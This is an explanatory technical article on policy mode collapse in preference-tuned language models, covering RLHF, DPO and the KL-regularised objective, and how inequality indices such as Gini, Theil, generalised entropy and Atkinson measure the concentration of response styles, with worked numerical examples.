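# Inequality indices as measures of reward concentration and policy mode collapse in preference-tuned language models

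## What is policy mode collapse, and what could be unequal about it?

Policy mode collapse is a large fall in the variety of a language model's responses. Most of the probability ends up on a few ways of answering, even though others would be acceptable. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is whatever chooses the actions. Here it is the language model, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The fall tends to appear after developers have tuned a model towards answers that people like. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, describe tuned models as less varied than the models they started from.

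Economists use inequality indices to measure how unevenly a population shares its income. The best known is the Gini coefficient, and all of them fall when some income moves from a richer person to a poorer one. These indices can also be applied to probabilities, because a policy divides a total probability of 1 among its possible answers, and a collapsed policy divides it very unevenly. Whether an index would be good at detecting collapse depends on which quantities it is calculated from, and choosing them requires some knowledge of how a model produces its probabilities.

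### From base model to tuned policy

A base model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. To generate a response, the model samples a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text so far and repeats. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This is usually written π(y | x), where π is the policy (here, the model), x is the prompt and y is the response.

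Base models continue text rather than answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model. Its continuation of "The president of the united states in 2006 was" starts with the right name, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the rights of plant breeders.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) deals with the drift. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the model trains on them, still by predicting the next token. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that made the full recipe widely known. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts at this stage.

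Comparing two answers is often easier than writing an ideal one, so the next step is to collect preference data. The InstructGPT labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The labellers agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, so the data contain a good deal of noise and personal taste.

A second network, the reward model, turns the comparisons into a score. It takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, r(x, y). The usual bridge between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

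P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

Raters are equally likely to pick either of two responses with equal scores, and they pick a response that scores 1 point higher about 73 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains. Reward therefore has no natural zero, unlike income.

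In the last step, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability towards the responses that scored well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A frozen copy of the SFT model is the reference policy, π_ref, and the algorithm penalises the tuned policy for departing from it.

### The objective and its solution

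For each prompt, RLHF seeks the policy that maximises expected reward minus a penalty:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The expectation is over responses drawn from π. KL measures how far π has moved from the reference policy, and the positive number β sets how heavily the objective penalizes that movement.

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is easiest to read beside Shannon entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a single distribution is:

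H(π) = −Σ π(y | x) log π(y | x)

where the sum runs over all responses. In words, it is the average surprise of a response, counting surprise as minus the logarithm of the probability. It equals zero when the policy always gives the same response, and it is largest when all responses are equally likely. The KL divergence compares two distributions:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

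The KL penalty takes the logarithm of how many times more likely tuning has made each response, then averages over the responses that the tuned policy gives. It is zero only when the tuned policy and the reference agree. If the tuned policy puts any probability on a response that is impossible under the reference, the penalty becomes infinite. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) credits this property with keeping degenerate outputs away. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states a lemma that links the penalty to entropy: −KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + Σ π(y | x) log π_ref(y | x). Penalizing KL therefore rewards both entropy and responses that were already likely under the reference.

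The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving the formula for r and substituting the result into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective. Because the tuned probability is the reference probability times an exponential of the reward, modest leads in reward can become large leads in probability.

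Opinions differ on whether the penalty protects variety. Rafailov and colleagues list preventing mode collapse as one of its purposes. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that the optimum gives every option some probability if the reference does. This guarantee is rather weak, since a probability of one in a billion satisfies it. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that under common settings the same optimum puts most of its probability on a single high-reward region. The two results are compatible because the first rules out only probabilities of exactly zero, while mode collapse, as defined above, depends on where most of the probability lies.

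Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same target by a shorter road. The exact solution expresses the reward through the two policies: r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x). In the Bradley–Terry formula the Z(x) terms cancel, because both responses answer the same prompt. What remains is a loss that trains the policy on the comparisons directly:

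−log σ( β log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)] )

with y_w the preferred response, y_l the rejected one and σ the logistic function. No separate reward model is necessary, and no sampling during training. The saving is considerable. In a comparison in *Tulu 3* (2024), an open training recipe, DPO took about 4 hours on one machine where the reinforcement learning route took about 28 hours on two, for similar scores.

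*Tulu 3* also named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. A correct solution to a mathematics problem received a reward of 10, and anything else received 0. Lambert describes current practice as SFT, then preference tuning, which is largely about style, then RLVR, so RLHF is now one component among several. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) followed that order, using DPO for preference tuning. The Allen Institute for AI released the model from every stage, so outsiders can measure variety before and after each one.

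Some current recipes omit the KL penalty, so the exact solution does not describe them. Karouzos and colleagues note that the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 has no such penalty. *MiMo* (2025) reports removing it from the training of another reasoning model, and *Learn from the Gap* (2026) says many recent works do the same. Removing the penalty sets β to zero, so the objective no longer includes the reference. Any policy that gives only top-scoring responses is then optimal, whether it gives a thousand different ones or the same one every time.

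### Where the term came from

Researchers used "mode collapse" to describe a common failure of generative adversarial networks, an earlier family of image generators that sometimes produced only a few kinds of picture. The term entered discussion of language models in November 2022 with *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post by a researcher writing as Janus, then at the company Conjecture.

Janus compared OpenAI's base model davinci with a tuned relative, text-davinci-002. Asked "are bugs real?", the tuned model gave nearly the same reply each time, saying roughly that there is no one answer. It often assigned more than 99 per cent probability to each successive token. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the probabilities,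 had little effect at 1.4 and produced incoherent text at 1.9.

The original title wrongly attributed the collapse to RLHF. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, Janus reported that text-davinci-002 had never gone through RLHF. A commenter there relayed OpenAI's description of the training as supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers had given the top score. Its successor, text-davinci-003, did go through RLHF. A 2023 post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, found no fixation on 97 in that model and no consistent tendency for the base model to have higher entropy. Janus's main example therefore can't be attributed to RLHF, but a handful of prompts on models whose training data nobody outside OpenAI could inspect is far too little evidence to rule out RLHF as a cause of mode collapse in general.

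In the 2023 post, Janus relayed an anecdote from Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, about a model that was trained too hard on a reward for positive sentiment and steered every story to a wedding party. A commenter objected that such a model might still have ordinary entropy from one token to the next, since a story that ends in a wedding can be worded in many ways. Measuring collapse by token-level entropy could therefore miss the similarity between whole stories.

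Model collapse is a separate problem that arises when models train on text that earlier models generated, and rare material disappears over successive rounds. Mode collapse can follow from a single round of tuning on human judgements, but it can also spread through generated text. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an undated note, observes that models without RLHF pick up ChatGPT's narrow style because so much of its output ends up in their training data.

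### Styles and their shares

The wedding parties show why it helps to count kinds of response instead of exact wordings. A style is a class of responses that one counts as the same way of answering, however one draws the class. A style share is the probability that the policy's response to a given prompt falls in that class. Suppose someone asks for advice, and replies open in one of five ways. The figures are invented:

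| Opening of the reply | Share before tuning | Share after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| A direct recommendation | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| A question back | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| A list of options | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| A short anecdote | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Tuning lowers the entropy of the shares from 1.54 nats, close to the maximum of 1.61 for five styles, to 0.74 nats. The KL divergence of the new shares from the old is 0.54 nats. All five styles still occur, but four in five replies now open with sympathy.

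This counts as mode collapse only if the other four openings were acceptable. If they had been rude or useless, the same figures would show an improvement. Entropy cannot distinguish the two cases. *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (Pan, Hong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two policies that have equal entropy but very unequal quality. An inequality index computed from the same five shares has the same limitation.

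### Three things that can be unequal

The table shows how probability is divided among styles. Mode collapse refers to inequality in these shares, which always sum to 1.

Reward can also be unequal among responses, but this is distinct from inequality in the policy's probabilities. Suppose that all replies with the same opening earn the same reward and that β is 0.1. The tuned shares then follow from rewards of about 0.26, 0.07 and 0.02 for the top three styles and 0 for the other two. If β is 1 and the rewards stay the same, sympathy's share reaches only 0.35. The rewards are just as unequal in both cases, but the policy collapses only when β is 0.1. Conversely, if every style earns the same reward, tuning leaves the shares unchanged, so a lopsided reference policy stays lopsided. "Reward concentration" can mean the degree to which either high reward or the probability that follows it belongs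 to few styles, so any measurement of it has to specify which.

Success can also be unequal among prompts. A policy that always solves half of its mathematics problems and never solves the rest has the same average as one that solves every problem half the time, but an inequality index over the success rates would distinguish them. Developers already act on this unevenness. The *MiMo* recipe drops prompts on which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, because its algorithm learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same prompt, and those prompts have none. But success rates don't measure variety. A policy that solves every problem by the same method every time has perfectly equal success across prompts but no variety of method.

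## What do inequality indices measure, and on which axioms do they rest?

An inequality index takes a list of holdings and returns one number. The number is zero when every holder has the same amount, and it rises as the holdings become more uneven. For a policy, the holders are styles and the holdings are the style shares. Here x₁, …, xₙ are the holdings of n holders, and μ is their mean. Style shares add up to 1, so their mean is 1/n.

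The Gini coefficient is half the average gap between two holders, as a fraction of the mean:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²μ)

In the earlier example of advice replies, the five openings had shares of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10 before tuning and 0.80, 0.10, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 after it. The differences in share within the ten pairs of openings add up to 1.00 before tuning and 3.26 after. The double sum in the Gini formula counts each pair twice and the denominator is 10, so tuning raises the Gini coefficient from 0.20 to 0.65.

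Many other formulas give higher values when holdings become more uneven. To choose among them, economists state axioms that any acceptable index must satisfy and rule out the formulas that violate them.

### Four axioms

The axiomatic approach goes back to Dalton's *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes* (1920). Dalton objected to unequal incomes because an extra pound does less for a rich person than for a poor one, so inequality wastes welfare. Dalton defined inequality as the welfare attainable if everyone had the same income, divided by the welfare actually attained. Since nobody knew exactly how welfare depends on income, Dalton proposed general principles for testing the measures statisticians already used. The modern list of such principles has four basic axioms.

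**Symmetry** means that an index depends only on the amounts, not on who holds them. If the tuned policy opened 80 per cent of its replies with an anecdote and 2 per cent with sympathy, instead of the reverse, the Gini coefficient would still be 0.65. An index therefore cannot show which style has taken over, or whether further training has replaced it with an equally dominant one.

The **transfer principle**, usually named after Pigou and Dalton, requires an index to fall when part of a larger holding moves to a smaller one, provided that the amount moved is less than the gap between them. Moving 0.10 from sympathy to direct recommendations in the tuned policy leaves them at 0.70 and 0.20, and the Gini coefficient falls from 0.65 to 0.61. Some familiar statistics violate this principle, including the average distance from the mean. Dalton pointed out that it would stay the same if a government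 paid for old-age pensions by taxing people just below the mean income. Likewise, four openings in the tuned policy lie below the mean of 0.20, and moving probability among them doesn't change the average distance as long as all four stay below the mean.

**Scale independence** means that multiplying every holding by the same number leaves the index unchanged. Counts of 300, 250, 200, 150 and 100 in a thousand replies give the same Gini coefficient as the corresponding shares. Dalton did not accept this axiom for incomes, because under the welfare definition, doubling everyone's real income reduces inequality, while changing the unit from pounds to shillings does not. Later economists adopted the axiom. The dispute does not affect style shares, because a policy's total probability is always 1.

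**Population replication** requires that an index stay the same when the whole population is copied. Two people with incomes of 1 and 3 have a Gini coefficient of 0.25, and so do four people with 1, 1, 3 and 3. Similarly, dividing every style in a policy into two equally common variants leaves the index unchanged, although dividing only one style would usually change it. A policy spread evenly over two styles and one spread evenly over two hundred both score zero if each list contains only the styles in use. An index can therefore be used to compare the variety of two policies only when both are measured against the same list of styles.

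Of the four axioms, only the transfer principle specifies which way an index should move, and ordinary people often reject it. Aymeric and Magdalou (2024) asked 1,028 people in France to compare pairs of income distributions, and their answers agreed with the principle in only 38 per cent of cases. Among those who passed four comprehension questions, agreement rose only to 52 per cent. One reason is that a transfer can reduce inequality between two people while leaving the poorest further behind. With incomes of 1, 2, 5 and 6, for example, a transfer of 1 from the third person to the second makes those two more equal, but the poorest person gains nothing and falls further behind the second. This objection has little force for styles, because a way of opening a reply can't be treated unfairly. Moving probability from a more common style to a rarer one always reduces the chance that two replies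 share a style, which is a good reason to count it as a gain in variety.

### When every index gives the same order

Infinitely many indices satisfy the axioms, but for many pairs of distributions they all give the same ranking. Lorenz curves show which pairs these are. With holders ordered from smallest to largest share, a Lorenz curve plots their cumulative share against the cumulative fraction of holders. The curve is a straight diagonal under perfect equality and lies below that diagonal otherwise. The Gini coefficient is twice the area between the diagonal and the curve.

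| Openings counted, rarest first | Running total before tuning | Running total after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The curve after tuning is lower at every point before the end. In mathematical terms, the tuned shares majorise the original ones. *Understanding Classical Decomposability of Inequality Measures* (Komarova, 2026) gives the usual definition, which starts from the largest item rather than the smallest. One list majorises another with the same total if its largest item is at least as large as the other's, its two largest items together are at least as large as the other's two largest, and so on down the list.

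A theorem of Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya links majorisation to transfers. As Aymeric and Magdalou state it for two distributions with the same mean, one Lorenz curve lies nowhere below the other exactly when a series of transfers from larger holders to smaller ones can turn the distribution with the lower curve into the other. In the example, four transfers from sympathy, which remains the largest share throughout, restore the shares before tuning: 0.15 to recommendations, 0.15 to questions, 0.12 to lists and 0.08 to anecdotes.

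Each transfer in the series lowers every index that obeys the transfer principle, so the whole series does too. By symmetry, it does not matter which holder has which amount. If two distributions have different totals or different numbers of holders, we can rescale them to a common mean by scale independence and copy them up to a common size by replication. For example, a list of three and a list of five both become lists of fifteen. Every index that satisfies the four axioms must therefore rank the tuned policy as more concentrated than the original.

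Much of this reasoning comes from *On the measurement of inequality* (Atkinson, 1970), which showed that distributions with the same mean can be ranked without choosing a particular welfare function only if their Lorenz curves do not cross. In a tribute, Aaberge and sixteen co-authors (2017) call the paper the starting point of the modern subject and note that Serge-Christophe Kolm had independently published similar ideas in 1969.

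When the curves cross, no series of equalising transfers leads from either distribution to the other, and the ranking depends on the index. For example, a lopsided policy might give one style 0.44 and four others 0.14 each, while a truncated policy gives four styles 0.25 each and never uses the fifth. The rarest style has a larger share in the lopsided policy (0.14 against 0), but the three rarest styles together have a larger share in the truncated one (0.50 against 0.42). The four axioms do not settle whether a dominant style or a missing style is the worse sign of collapse, which is a question of judgement. Stronger assumptions allow some further comparisons. For these, *More on the measurement of inequality* (Atkinson, 2008; written in 1973) uses third-order stochastic dominance, which in effect gives more weight to transfers among the smaller holders.

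### The generalised entropy family

The generalised entropy indices replace the gaps between pairs with a comparison of each holding to the mean. The form that Kawakubo and Kakamu (2025), in *Multilevel Decomposition of Generalized Entropy Measures Using Constrained Bayes Estimation*, use is, with α for the parameter,

GE(α) = [1 / (α(α − 1))] · [(1/n) Σ (xᵢ/μ)^α − 1]

for any α other than 0 and 1. At those two values the formula would divide by zero, but it approaches a definite limit at each. The limit at 1 is the Theil index, or Theil T:

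T = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ/μ) log(xᵢ/μ)

The limit at 0 is the mean log deviation:

MLD = −(1/n) Σ log(xᵢ/μ)

For style shares, xᵢ/μ is n times the share, so the Theil index equals log n minus the Shannon entropy of the shares. In the example, the Theil index therefore rises from 0.065 to 0.867 as entropy falls from 1.54 to 0.74 nats. At α = 2 the index is half the squared coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), and it rises from 0.063 to 1.135.

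A high value of the parameter α gives more weight to differences among the large holders, and a low value gives more weight to differences among the small ones. Suppose 0.01 of the tuned policy's probability moves either from sympathy (0.80) to recommendations (0.10) or from recommendations to questions (0.05). At α = 2, the first move lowers the index 17 times as much as the second. For the Theil index the ratio is about 4, and for the mean log deviation the two moves have almost the same effect. The Gini coefficient falls by exactly 0.004 in both cases, because its response depends on the difference in rank between the two holders, which is one in both cases.

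The Gini coefficient can therefore give two quite different distributions the same value. Kawakubo and Kakamu construct a pair with equal means and equal Gini coefficients. The first is more unequal at α = −2 and the second at α = 2, with the order switching somewhere between 0 and 1. In their Japanese income data, Tokyo ranks among the most unequal prefectures when α is large and lower down when it is small, because its inequality is mostly among people with high incomes. For a detector of mode collapse, α likewise determines whether the growth of a leading style or the loss of rare ones affects the reading more.

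### The Atkinson family

Atkinson reached a closely related set of indices by returning to welfare. The method, as *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) explains, starts from the explicit value judgements of a hypothetical independent judge. It then asks what single income, if everyone received it, the judge would consider as good as the actual distribution. The index is the proportion by which that equivalent income falls short of the mean:

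A(ε) = 1 − [(1/n) Σ (xᵢ/μ)^(1 − ε)]^(1/(1 − ε))

The parameter ε is the judge's aversion to inequality. At ε = 0, only the total matters and the index is always zero. As ε grows, small incomes count for more, and in the limit only the smallest counts. At ε = 1, the bracketed expression becomes the geometric mean of the ratios xᵢ/μ. The World Bank handbook *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* states that an Atkinson index always lies between 0 and 1.

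With ε = 0.5, the index rises from 0.033 to 0.388 in the running example. If the shares were incomes, a judge with this degree of inequality aversion would give up 39 per cent of the total to have the rest divided equally. This interpretation does not apply to probabilities, because styles gain no welfare from their shares. The index still ranks policies validly, but the argument for choosing a particular ε no longer applies. Even for incomes, Atkinson found that the ranking of countries was highly sensitive to ε.

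The Atkinson index with aversion ε is a rescaling of the generalised entropy index with α = 1 − ε, so the two always rank distributions in the same order. The Atkinson family's fixed range is convenient, but the family has no member corresponding to α above 1, where large holders have the most influence, because ε cannot be negative.

### What happens when a style disappears

The table below adds a case in which the tuned policy stops using anecdotes. Their 0.02 share goes to lists of options, so the shares are 0.80, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.

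| Index | Before tuning | After tuning | After tuning, no anecdotes | Maximum for five styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Mean log deviation, GE(0) | 0.070 | 0.979 | infinite | infinite |
| Theil T, GE(1) | 0.065 | 0.867 | 0.901 | 1.609 |
| GE(2) | 0.063 | 1.135 | 1.138 | 2.000 |
| Atkinson, ε = 0.5 | 0.033 | 0.388 | 0.450 | 0.800 |
| Atkinson, ε = 1 | 0.068 | 0.624 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

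Losing one rare style barely affects the Gini coefficient or GE(2), but it makes the mean log deviation infinite, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Every other generalised entropy index with α at or below 0 also becomes infinite. The Atkinson index reaches its maximum of 1 for any ε of 1 or more, since a geometric mean is zero if any term is zero. These indices then cannot distinguish the truncated policy, with four equally common styles and one unused, from a policy that uses a single style for every reply. They also rank the truncated policy as more concentrated than the tuned policy, in which sympathy opens four replies in five. Analysts could avoid the zero by adding a small constant to every share, but the result would then depend on the constant.

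The other indices remain usable, but they can disagree when Lorenz curves cross. The Gini coefficient and GE(2) are higher for the lopsided policy than for the truncated one (Gini 0.24 vs. 0.20, GE(2) 0.18 vs. 0.125). The Theil index and the Atkinson index at ε = 0.5 are lower for the lopsided policy (Theil 0.147 vs. 0.223, Atkinson 0.067 vs. 0.200).

The sizes of the increases in the table are not comparable across indices. GE(2) rises eighteenfold with tuning while the Gini coefficient roughly triples, but this does not make GE(2) six times as good at detecting collapse. The axioms constrain only how an index ranks distributions, and squaring an index would keep the same ranking but make every proportional increase larger.

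### Splitting inequality by group

A fifth axiom, additive decomposability, excludes many more indices. It requires that, when holders are divided into groups, total inequality equals a weighted sum of the inequality within each group, plus the inequality that would remain if every holder had their group's average. Shorrocks (1980), in *The Class of Additively Decomposable Inequality Measures*, derived all the measures that satisfy this condition under fairly weak restrictions. Those that are also scale independent form a one-parameter family, now known as generalised entropy, which includes both of Theil's formulas and the squared coefficient of variation.

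A group with a fraction λ of the holders and a share s of the total has weight λ^(1−α) · s^α. These weights are guaranteed to add up to 1 only at α = 0, where they are the groups' fractions of the population, and at α = 1, where they are the groups' shares of the total. Weighting by population singles out the mean log deviation, and weighting by income singles out the Theil index. Komarova traces these results to Shorrocks and to Bourguignon (1979), in *Decomposable Income Inequality Measures*. Komarova also shows that combining the Theil index with population weights can produce a nonsensical negative value for inequality between groups.

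Suppose that sympathy and anecdotes form a warm family of openings, and that recommendations, questions and lists form a practical family. After tuning, the warm family has 0.82 of the probability and the practical one 0.18. The Theil index of 0.867 then splits into three parts:

- 0.372 from the difference between the two families' average shares
- 0.474 from inequality inside the warm family, where sympathy has nearly displaced anecdotes
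- 0.021 from inequality inside the practical family

More than half of the measured concentration is therefore within the families, so an analyst who sorted replies only into warm and practical would miss it.

The Gini coefficient is not the sum of a between-family part and a within-family part. Replacing each opening's share by its family average gives a Gini coefficient of 0.42. Pairs inside the warm family add 0.156 and pairs inside the practical family add 0.028, for a total of 0.604, but the full coefficient is 0.652. The remaining 0.048 comes from overlap between the families. The warm family has the larger average share, but its anecdotes are rarer than every practical opening, and the difference between the averages does not capture these reversed gaps. The residual is zero when the groups' ranges do not overlap.

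Because of the overlap, the Gini coefficient is also not subgroup consistent. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* notes that inequality can rise in one group while the overall coefficient falls, even if the other groups and all the group averages stay the same. For example, suppose one family has four styles with shares of 0.06, 0.08, 0.16 and 0.28, and another has two with 0.20 and 0.22. If the four shares change to 0.02, 0.12, 0.18 and 0.26, the Gini coefficient inside that family rises from 0.319 to 0.336, but the overall coefficient falls from 0.260 to 0.253. Someone tracking the overall figure would report more even use of styles, although use within one family had become less even.

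Atkinson indices avoid this problem, although they are not additively decomposable. They meet a weaker requirement, that overall inequality be computable from each group's size, mean and inequality. *Inequality Decomposition by Population Subgroups* (Shorrocks, 1984) shows that the indices meeting this requirement are the additively decomposable ones and increasing transformations of them, such as the Atkinson indices.

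### Six criteria from signal processing

Engineers have a similar problem when they ask how sparse a signal is, meaning how far a few coefficients contain most of its energy. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tested fifteen measures against six criteria, four of them adapted from Dalton:

| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Robin Hood | A transfer from a larger coefficient to a smaller one lowers sparsity |
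| Scaling | Multiplying all coefficients by a constant has no effect |
| Rising Tide | Adding a constant to all coefficients lowers sparsity, unless they are already equal |
| Cloning | Copying the whole list has no effect |
| Bill Gates | Once one coefficient is large enough, making it larger still raises sparsity |
| Babies | Adding a zero to the list raises sparsity |

Many measures failed on very simple cases. A Robin Hood transfer turns the list 0, 1, 3, 5 into 0, 2, 3, 4, but the sum of the coefficients, which engineers often use as a measure of sparsity, is 9 for both. Only two of the fifteen measures met the cloning criterion. Only the Gini coefficient met all six criteria, so Hurley and Rickard recommended it.

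The result supports the Gini coefficient less strongly than it appears to, because the fifteen measures tested did not include the Theil index, the rest of the generalised entropy family or the Atkinson indices. Two of the fifteen are named after Shannon and met none of the criteria, but neither uses the Theil index's formula. Hurley and Rickard also prove that Robin Hood and Scaling together imply Bill Gates, and that these two combined with Cloning imply Babies. Rising Tide follows as well, because adding a constant to every value and then rescaling to the old total raises the Lorenz curve. Any index that strictly obeys the four basic axioms therefore meets all six criteria, so the Theil index, GE(2) and the Atkinson index at ε = 0.5 would all have passed.

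Most of the criteria make sense for style shares. Robin Hood is the transfer principle, and Bill Gates describes a policy giving ever more of its probability to one style. For Rising Tide, adding 0.10 to each of the five tuned shares and rescaling them to sum to 1 is equivalent to having the policy choose an opening uniformly at random one time in three. This lowers the Gini coefficient from 0.65 to 0.43, as the criterion requires.

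Cloning is harder to defend. Hurley and Rickard call it somewhat controversial and justify it by arguing that the measure should stabilize as one draws more coefficients from the same distribution. With a fixed list of styles, however, more draws from a policy make the estimated shares more precise without lengthening the list. Cloning was the only criterion the Hoyer measure failed, so without it the Hoyer measure would have tied with the Gini coefficient. For style shares on a fixed list, the Hoyer measure depends only on the sum of squared shares, so it ranks policies exactly as GE(2) does.

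The Babies axiom causes the most trouble in practice. If an analyst adds five styles that the policy never uses, such as replying in Latin verse, the Gini coefficient before tuning rises from 0.20 to 0.60, though the policy has not changed. That is nearly as high as the tuned policy's coefficient on the original list. Counting an unused style is reasonable only if a reply in that style would have been acceptable.

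Hurley and Rickard also tested measures on lists of ones and zeros, gradually raising the probability of a zero. Kurtosis, a common measure of how peaked a distribution is, hardly moved until the lists were very sparse, while the Gini coefficient and the Hoyer measure tracked the change much better. A monitor based on kurtosis would therefore give little warning before a policy had almost fully collapsed.

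## Does an inequality index say anything that entropy does not?

With a fixed list of styles, most inequality indices are entropies on a different scale, so each ranks policies in the same order as the corresponding entropy. The Gini coefficient is an exception. Inequality indices and entropies differ more when the list of styles changes or when an analyst pools the replies to many prompts, and those cases matter more for detecting collapse.

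### Most indices are rescaled entropies

Suppose the list has K styles with shares p₁, …, p_K. The ratio of a share p to the mean is then Kp, and the Theil index, as the previous section noted, is

T = log K − H

where H is the Shannon entropy of the shares, so whenever one rises the other falls by the same amount. The link is no accident. Henri Theil introduced entropy to the social sciences as a measure of both population diversity and income inequality, as *The Divergence Index* (2015) recounts.

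Putting the ratio Kp into the generalised entropy index of order 2 gives

GE(2) = ½ [(1/K) Σ (Kp)² − 1] = (K·S − 1)/2

where S = Σ p² is the Simpson concentration, the chance that two replies share a style. Competition lawyers use the same sum, under the name Herfindahl–Hirschman index, to measure how far a few firms dominate a market.

The rest of the family needs one more idea, which comes from ecology. A Hill number is an effective number of species: the number of equally common species that would be as diverse as the actual community. For styles, the Hill number of order q is

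D = (Σ p^q)^(1/(1 − q))

If N styles are equally common, the sum is N^(1 − q), and the outer exponent turns it back into N. As q approaches 1, the formula tends to exp(H), and at q = 2 it equals 1/S. Raising the order q gives common styles more weight relative to rare ones. In *Entropy and diversity*, Leinster (2020) uses the great apes to show how much this weighting can matter. There are eight species, but 99.99 per cent of all individuals are human, so for many purposes there is effectively one species.

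The Atkinson index with aversion ε averages (Kp)^q over the styles, with q = 1 − ε. That average is K^(q − 1) · Σ p^q, and since Σ p^q = D^(1 − q), it equals (D/K)^(1 − q). Raising it to the power 1/q and subtracting from 1 gives, for ε between 0 and 1,

A = 1 − (D/K)^(ε/(1 − ε))

where D is the Hill number of order 1 − ε. By the same steps, a generalised entropy index with positive α (other than 1) is

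GE(α) = [(K/D)^(α − 1) − 1] / [α(α − 1)]

with D of order α. All these indices depend on the shares only through D/K, the effective number of styles as a fraction of the number listed. If K is fixed, each one ranks policies exactly as the Hill number of its order does, in reverse. The logarithm of a Hill number is called the Rényi entropy, and Shannon entropy is the case q = 1. Hariharan, Krishnan and Deshpande (2026), in *On Measures of Dissimilarity on the Majorization Simplex*, describe a "Rényi–Theil index", log K minus the Rényi entropy, which extends the Theil index to other orders.

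For the five openings of advice replies, the effective numbers are:

| Order | Before tuning | After tuning | Measure with the same ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | Number of styles in use |
| 0.5 | 4.83 | 3.06 | Atkinson, ε = 0.5 |
| 1 | 4.69 | 2.10 | Theil T |
| 2 | 4.44 | 1.53 | GE(2) |
| Infinite | 3.33 | 1.25 | Share of the commonest style |

The mean log deviation falls outside this scheme, but it is still related to entropy. The Theil index is the KL divergence of the policy's shares from equal shares, so it is what the RLHF penalty would be over styles if the reference policy used every style equally. The mean log deviation is the same divergence with the two distributions swapped, which is why it becomes infinite when a style disappears, while the Theil index stays finite.

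Someone who already tracks entropy on a fixed list therefore learns nothing new from the Theil index. Any alarm threshold for one converts exactly into a threshold for the other. Choosing among these indices means choosing an order, and the result is usually easier to read as an effective number. The ecologist Lou Jost argues in *Entropy and diversity* that entropies are not themselves diversities and become intuitive only after this conversion. For example, when a policy goes from 64 equally common styles to 32, its effective number of styles falls by half, but its entropy falls by only a sixth, from 4.16 to 3.47 nats.

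### Where the Gini coefficient differs

The Gini coefficient depends on the order of the shares as well as their sizes. Number the styles from the commonest (1) to the rarest (K). In the sum of gaps between pairs, style j enters with a plus sign against the K − j rarer styles and with a minus sign against the j − 1 commoner ones. Adding these up gives

G = (K + 1 − 2R)/K, where R = Σ j · pⱼ

R is the average number of guesses needed to find the style of a reply, starting with the most common style and working down. In the running example, tuning lowers it from 2.50 to 1.37. Shannon entropy has a similar interpretation. *Measuring Diversity in Heterogeneous Information Networks* (Ramaciotti Morales, Lamarche-Perrin and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find an item's type. These questions can rule out several styles at once. Entropy, which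 is strictly a lower bound on that average, falls from 2.23 to 1.07 bits.

*Gintropy* (2020) points out similarities in how the Gini and entropy formulas are constructed, but similar formulas can still rank policies differently. Consider two policies with four styles each:

| | One favourite | Two favourites |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 0.52, 0.16, 0.16, 0.16 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.10, 0.10 |
| Running totals, rarest first | 0.16, 0.32, 0.48, 1 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.60, 1 |
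| Gini | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Theil T | 0.167 | 0.193 |
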